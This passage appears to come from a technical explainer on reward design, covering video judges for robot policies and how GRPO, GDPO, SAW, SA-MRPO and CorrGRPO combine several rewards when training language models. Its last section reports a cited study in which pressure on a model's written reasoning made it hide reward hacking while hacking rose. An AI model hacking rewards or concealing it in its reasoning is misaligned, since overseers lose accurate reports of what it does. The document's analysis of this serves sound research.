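The scores in the middle column are GPT-4.1's ratings of videos. RDA used a similar judge, GPT-5, to choose its rewards, which may have given it an advantage over Eureka. RDA also had trouble with conflicting reward terms. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it.

### What do human ratings add?

Two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips on whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so naturally. Their completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark scores for robot arms (0.78) but poorly for assistive robots (0.36) and humanoids (0.26).

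Of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids, 70 were the lowest possible, so the nine high-scoring policies that the researchers judged unnatural were typical. High scores didn't make the movement worse; the flaw was in the benchmark's human-written reward, which covers posture, speed and effort but doesn't measure how natural the movement is. The researchers showed how little this reward demands by writing two policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, which scored about as high as the learned ones.

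This study is small, its two raters knew its purpose, and both rated completion for only 24 clips. They agreed less about naturalness than about completion. Unnatural success was also much less common across all the tasks, where 11 of the 75 clips that the raters judged largely complete looked unnatural. These limits don't cast doubt on the example of hopping backwards, which is clearly not walking.

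A person or model watching a video of the scratching robot could easily approve of it even though it pressed dangerously hard on the patient's arm, because force is hard to see in a video. A judge needs the force readings as well as the images. The image-reading judge in BIRD was also least accurate on the best policies, where its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for people's ratings. A loop that relies on such a judge may stop improving its agents once they become good.

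### What do people still have to supply?

Language models save the most work on the first draft of a reward function. Lee and colleagues found that agents trained on Eureka's rewards succeeded 87% of the time on 12 robot-arm tasks, compared with 74% for the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards. Few designers would write and test 40 rewards for one task. But the computation is considerable, with BIRD's humanoid searches each taking about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

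People still have to describe the situation correctly. In the racing study, Ma and colleagues had to name and comment the game's variables clearly before the model could use them. The BIRD researchers found that some task descriptions were inaccurate and that some camera views hid the outcome, though a model still scored those clips. They noticed the bad views only because people watched the videos.

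Human comments also made a large difference to the racing agents. In each round, a model that could read images picked the best agent, and a researcher described that agent's faults in a few sentences. In another version, a language model wrote the comments instead. In the table, a run is acceptable if its agent spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five Sophy agents.

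| Rewards written per round | Who commented | Acceptable runs | Runs that beat Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 1 | Person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 | Language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The model was fairly good at choosing between agents. It agreed with people 74% of the time, compared with 79% agreement among people. It was much less successful at writing comments to guide the search. With one person's comments, even a single reward per round produced more acceptable runs than ten per round without them.

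"Good sportsmanship" doesn't specify how many places in a race are worth one collision, so the model has to guess when it sets the weights. The reward is a short program with its weights written out, so a person can check the guess before training by working out the break-even collision rate.

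## How are several rewards combined when language models are trained?

When the agent is a language model, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and a trajectory is a complete answer. Most of the reward usually comes at the end, from a score for the whole answer.

A program can score terms such as correctness (whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or code passes its tests), format (whether the answer has the required structure) and length (how many tokens it uses). Other terms need judgement. A safety term might penalise an agent for obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page. A style term covers qualities such as tone and clarity, and its score often comes from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers. A rubric lists criteria for a particular kind of prompt, such as "mentions the drug's main side effect", and another language model usually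 decides whether the answer meets each one.

### A recipe with seven weights

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models to write Python programs with this reward:

| Term | Weight | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.05 | Code in the required format |
| Syntax | 0.05 | Valid Python |
| Compilation | 0.05 | Code that compiles |
| Running | 0.25 | No errors while running |
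| Correctness | 0.60 | Passing every test |
| Structure | 0.30 | Similarity to a reference program, from 0 to 1 |
| Speed | 0.20 | Fraction of the reference's running time saved, if every test passes |

The weights rank the clear cases correctly. A well-formatted program that passes every test earns at least 1.00, and one that fails a test earns at most 0.70. The smaller terms give a weak model something to learn from before it can pass any tests.

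The structure term is a method term, and it can make a faster program earn less than a slower one. A copy of the reference program earns 1.30. A program that uses a different algorithm and has a structural similarity of 0.5 loses 0.15, so it has to run in a quarter of the reference's time to earn the same. If it only halves the running time, it earns less than the copy.

### How GRPO loses information

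Many teams train on such sums with GRPO, which has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares them. Each answer's advantage is

A = (its total reward − the group's average total) / (the group's standard deviation)

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation can hide how much better one answer is. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two answers, one of which earns nothing. If the other answer earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. If it earns both, the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are -0.71 and 0.71 in both cases.

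GDPO, their alternative, applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results.

| Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GDPO also rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the learning steps larger.

GRPO still favours the right answer in both cases and loses only the size of the difference. When two answers have equal totals, it can't separate them. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO can, and give the example of three answers that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. But with equal weights, GDPO can't separate these answers either, because their normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58, −1.15 and −0.58, −0.58, 1.15, which cancel exactly. GDPO separates equal totals only when the rewards vary by different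 amounts within the group.

### Normalising each reward changes what its weight means

Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation changes how much a point of one reward counts relative to a point of another, as it did for the delivery robot's seconds and collisions. Under GDPO, a point of a reward with weight w and standard deviation σ counts for w/σ.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which 8 are correct and 15 have the right format. The standard deviation is about 0.52 for correctness and 0.25 for format, so under GDPO a point for format counts about twice as much as a point for correctness, even if the designer gave them equal weights. If the one badly formatted answer is correct, GDPO gives it −2.8, while a wrong answer in the right format gets −0.7. GRPO would rate the two equally.

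How much a format error counts relative to a wrong answer also changes from prompt to prompt. On a harder prompt where only one answer in 16 is correct, the two rewards vary equally and count equally. A weight under GDPO therefore sets how much one standard deviation of a reward matters, which is harder to judge than how many format errors are as bad as one wrong answer.

### Does GDPO train better models?

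Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, where a model has to choose a software function and fill in its inputs. They trained two small models five times with each method.

| Model size | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | Accuracy | 39.2% | 40.9% |
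| 3 billion parameters | Correct format | 81.6% | 82.2% |

The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could change the unnormalised total by six times as much. Normalising each reward removes that advantage. Some of the improvement in format may therefore come from the format reward's higher effective weight instead of from finer distinctions between answers. A GRPO run with a larger format weight would help distinguish these explanations.

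A simpler fix is to leave out GRPO's division, so that totals of 0 and 2 give advantages of −1 and 1. The smaller model, trained this way, formatted its answers correctly 0% of the time.

In mathematics, the rewards were one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than those trained with GRPO in all 15 comparisons. They were more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. The largest accuracy gain was on AIME, a hard American school competition, where the smallest model got 29.4% of problems right with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before training, it had scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers were over the limit. GDPO reduced that share to 6.5%, so it mainly shortened the answers, with little loss of accuracy.

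For code, Liu and colleagues combined test results with a length reward that counted only if every test passed. GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points on all four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer errors and exceeded the length limit less often.

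### Why a low weight may not mean a low priority

In the mathematics runs, the smallest model reached almost a full score for length within the first 100 of 500 training steps, while its correctness fell. Liu and colleagues tried to give correctness more priority in a 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and keeping the correctness weight at 1. The share of AIME answers over the length limit moved by no more than 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

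They conclude that a model will often pursue an easy reward whatever its weight. That is probably part of the explanation, since nearly any answer can be cut short but a correct one takes skill. But the weights may also have been higher than they looked. Suppose a long answer to some problem is right 60% of the time and a short one 20%. Leaving normalisation aside, the expected rewards are:

| Length reward | Length weight | Long answer | Short answer |
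|---|---|---|---|
| Always available | 1 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Always available | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Always available | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Only if correct | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

When the length reward is always available, a weight of 0.5 means the model earns more expected reward by keeping its answer short, unless the extra length raises the chance of being right by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems meet that condition, so a model that ignores correctness at this weight may be maximizing the reward as specified.

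GRPO can also cancel a weight altogether. If every answer in a group is wrong, their totals differ only in the length reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes that reward's weight. Totals of 0 and 0.25 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, just as totals of 0 and 1 would. GDPO applies its weights after the division, so they don't cancel in this way, but models trained with it barely responded to the smaller weight changes either.

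The remedy that Liu and colleagues tested is a conditional reward, like the formatting bonus for correct answers that helped the medical search model. The easy reward counts only if the hard one reaches a threshold:

length reward = 1 if the answer is short enough and correct, otherwise 0

A group of wrong answers now gives the model no reason to shorten them. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model did as follows:

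| Method | Length reward | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Always available | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | Always available | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | Only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the conditional reward beat the untrained model. On the other four benchmarks, adding the condition changed GDPO's accuracy by −0.4 to +1.9 percentage points, while GRPO's fell or stayed the same. The weights also became easier to use, because lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers.

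Even with the condition, a model can earn more reward by giving up some accuracy for shorter answers, so Liu and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that it forces a model to maximise the more important reward first. With a length weight of 1, a correct short answer earns twice as much as a correct long one, so short answers have the higher expected reward whenever they are more than half as likely to be right as long ones. If long answers are right 90% of the time and short ones 50%, the expected rewards are 0.9 and 1.0. A designer who can't accept that loss of accuracy needs a lower weight or a limit on length enforced by a multiplier. The condition also removes any reward for keeping wrong answers short, which may explain some of the long answers in the table.

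### Weights that follow the model's progress

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed weights fail because a model learns its rewards at different speeds. In one of the paper's tool-calling runs, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward rose quickly only after that. Small random differences in the reward the model has already learned can then outweigh differences in the one it is still learning. GDPO can make this worse, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation inflates those random differences.

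SAW recalculates the weights for every batch, making each reward's weight proportional to its coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its average). For a yes-or-no reward earned by a fraction p of the answers, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). If 80% of answers have the right format and 20% are correct, the coefficients are 0.5 and 2, so format gets 20% of the weight and correctness gets 80%. A designer can multiply these weights by fixed factors to prioritize some rewards.

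The method assumes that variation means there is something to learn. A faulty grader that gives points to 1% of answers at random also produces a high coefficient, so SAW would put a lot of weight on noise.

SAW's gains over equal fixed weights were small. On a tool-calling benchmark, it raised GRPO's score by 1.0 percentage point for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger, and GDPO's by 0.2 and 1.0. The scores that He and colleagues report are averages over four evaluations of each model, which don't show how much the results would vary if the models were trained again. Without SAW, the larger model scored higher with GRPO than with GDPO (36.3% to 35.6%), the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found on an earlier version of the benchmark.

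Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, instead lower a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, normalises each reward as GDPO does and then uses

new weight = designer's weight × (1 − s)^γ

where s runs from 0 when the average reward is at its minimum to 1 when it is at its maximum. γ here controls how strongly the weights respond, and has nothing to do with discounting. With γ = 1, the example above again gives a ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of correctness. The two rules differ more for rare rewards. If 1% of answers earn one reward and 50% earn another, SAW gives the rare reward ten times as much weight, while SA-MRPO gives it about twice as much.

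SA-MRPO assumes that a reward far below its maximum can still improve. If the model cannot solve the remaining problems, their reward will keep a high weight without effect, much as a multiplier keeps rising when no behaviour can meet its limit. The method also does not protect what the model has already learned. In 15 comparisons on mathematics, it was more accurate than GDPO in 12 but exceeded the length limit more often in 10. Each result came from a single training run.

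Wang and colleagues also compared several methods directly by training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with short answers, using two or three training runs per method.

| Method | Average accuracy, four benchmarks | AIME accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 33.2% | 8.3% | 834 |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 42.6% | 22.2% | 487 |
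| SAW | 47.4% | 25.6% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 28.3% | 856 |

Both adaptive methods were far more accurate than GRPO, with answers of about the same length. Their lead over GDPO is harder to interpret because their answers were about 75% longer than GDPO's. The comparison doesn't include GDPO with a smaller fixed length weight, which might also have produced longer and more accurate answers. The gap between SA-MRPO and SAW is about the size of the variation between training runs. Every method also lost a great deal of accuracy on AIME, the hardest of the four benchmarks, though this loss isn't visible in the averages for SAW and SA-MRPO.

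SA-MRPO requires choosing γ instead of a schedule for the weights. Moderate changes in γ had little effect here. Raising it from 0.75 to 1 increased the average correctness reward from 0.533 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.923 to 0.899.

### Allowing for rewards that rise and fall together

CorrGRPO, the method that Hu and colleagues tested with the seven-term coding reward, keeps the designer's weights fixed and changes only what GRPO divides by. The variance of a total is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of terms, including each term paired with itself. When terms rise and fall together, the total varies more, so GRPO divides by a larger number and takes smaller steps. But a term with a large range can dominate this sum, and in one of the paper's examples a single reward accounts for 91% of it.

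CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1:

A = (total reward − average total) / √(sum of all pairwise correlations)

This assumes that the step size should depend on how closely the rewards agree, not on the numerical range of any one of them. Because the numerator stays the same, a weight keeps its ordinary meaning within a group, unlike under GDPO.

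Hu and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often the models' programs passed every test on four coding benchmarks. CorrGRPO's average was 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher than GRPO's. GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points better at the largest. CorrGRPO's average over two tool-calling benchmarks was about 2.7 points higher than GRPO's with both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, two of the models they tested.

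These results raise doubt about how much the distinctions GRPO loses matter. When two answers have totals of 0 and 1, only one reward varies, so CorrGRPO divides by 1 and the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5. When the totals are 0 and 2, the two rewards agree perfectly and the four correlations add up to 4, so CorrGRPO divides by 2 and the advantages are again −0.5 and 0.5. CorrGRPO therefore treats the two cases alike, as GRPO does, but it still did better than GDPO on code.

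The formula could produce enormous advantages when rewards conflict. If two rewards are perfectly opposed within a group, their correlations add up to zero, and only a tiny constant keeps the denominator above zero. If the weights are unequal, the totals still differ, and those differences are divided by a number close to zero. This should be rare with the coding reward, where most terms improve together, but it could easily happen when each prompt has only a few answers and correctness trades off against length.

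### Training pressure on the model's written reasoning

All of these methods assume that each reward measures the right thing. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a counterexample from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by reading the model's reasoning would have thought that hacking was becoming rarer.

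In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The model therefore probably stopped mentioning hacking in the other run because its written reasoning affected its score. A reward that depends on what a model writes about hacking can change the writing without reducing the hacking, and a larger weight would probably only make the model mention hacking less.
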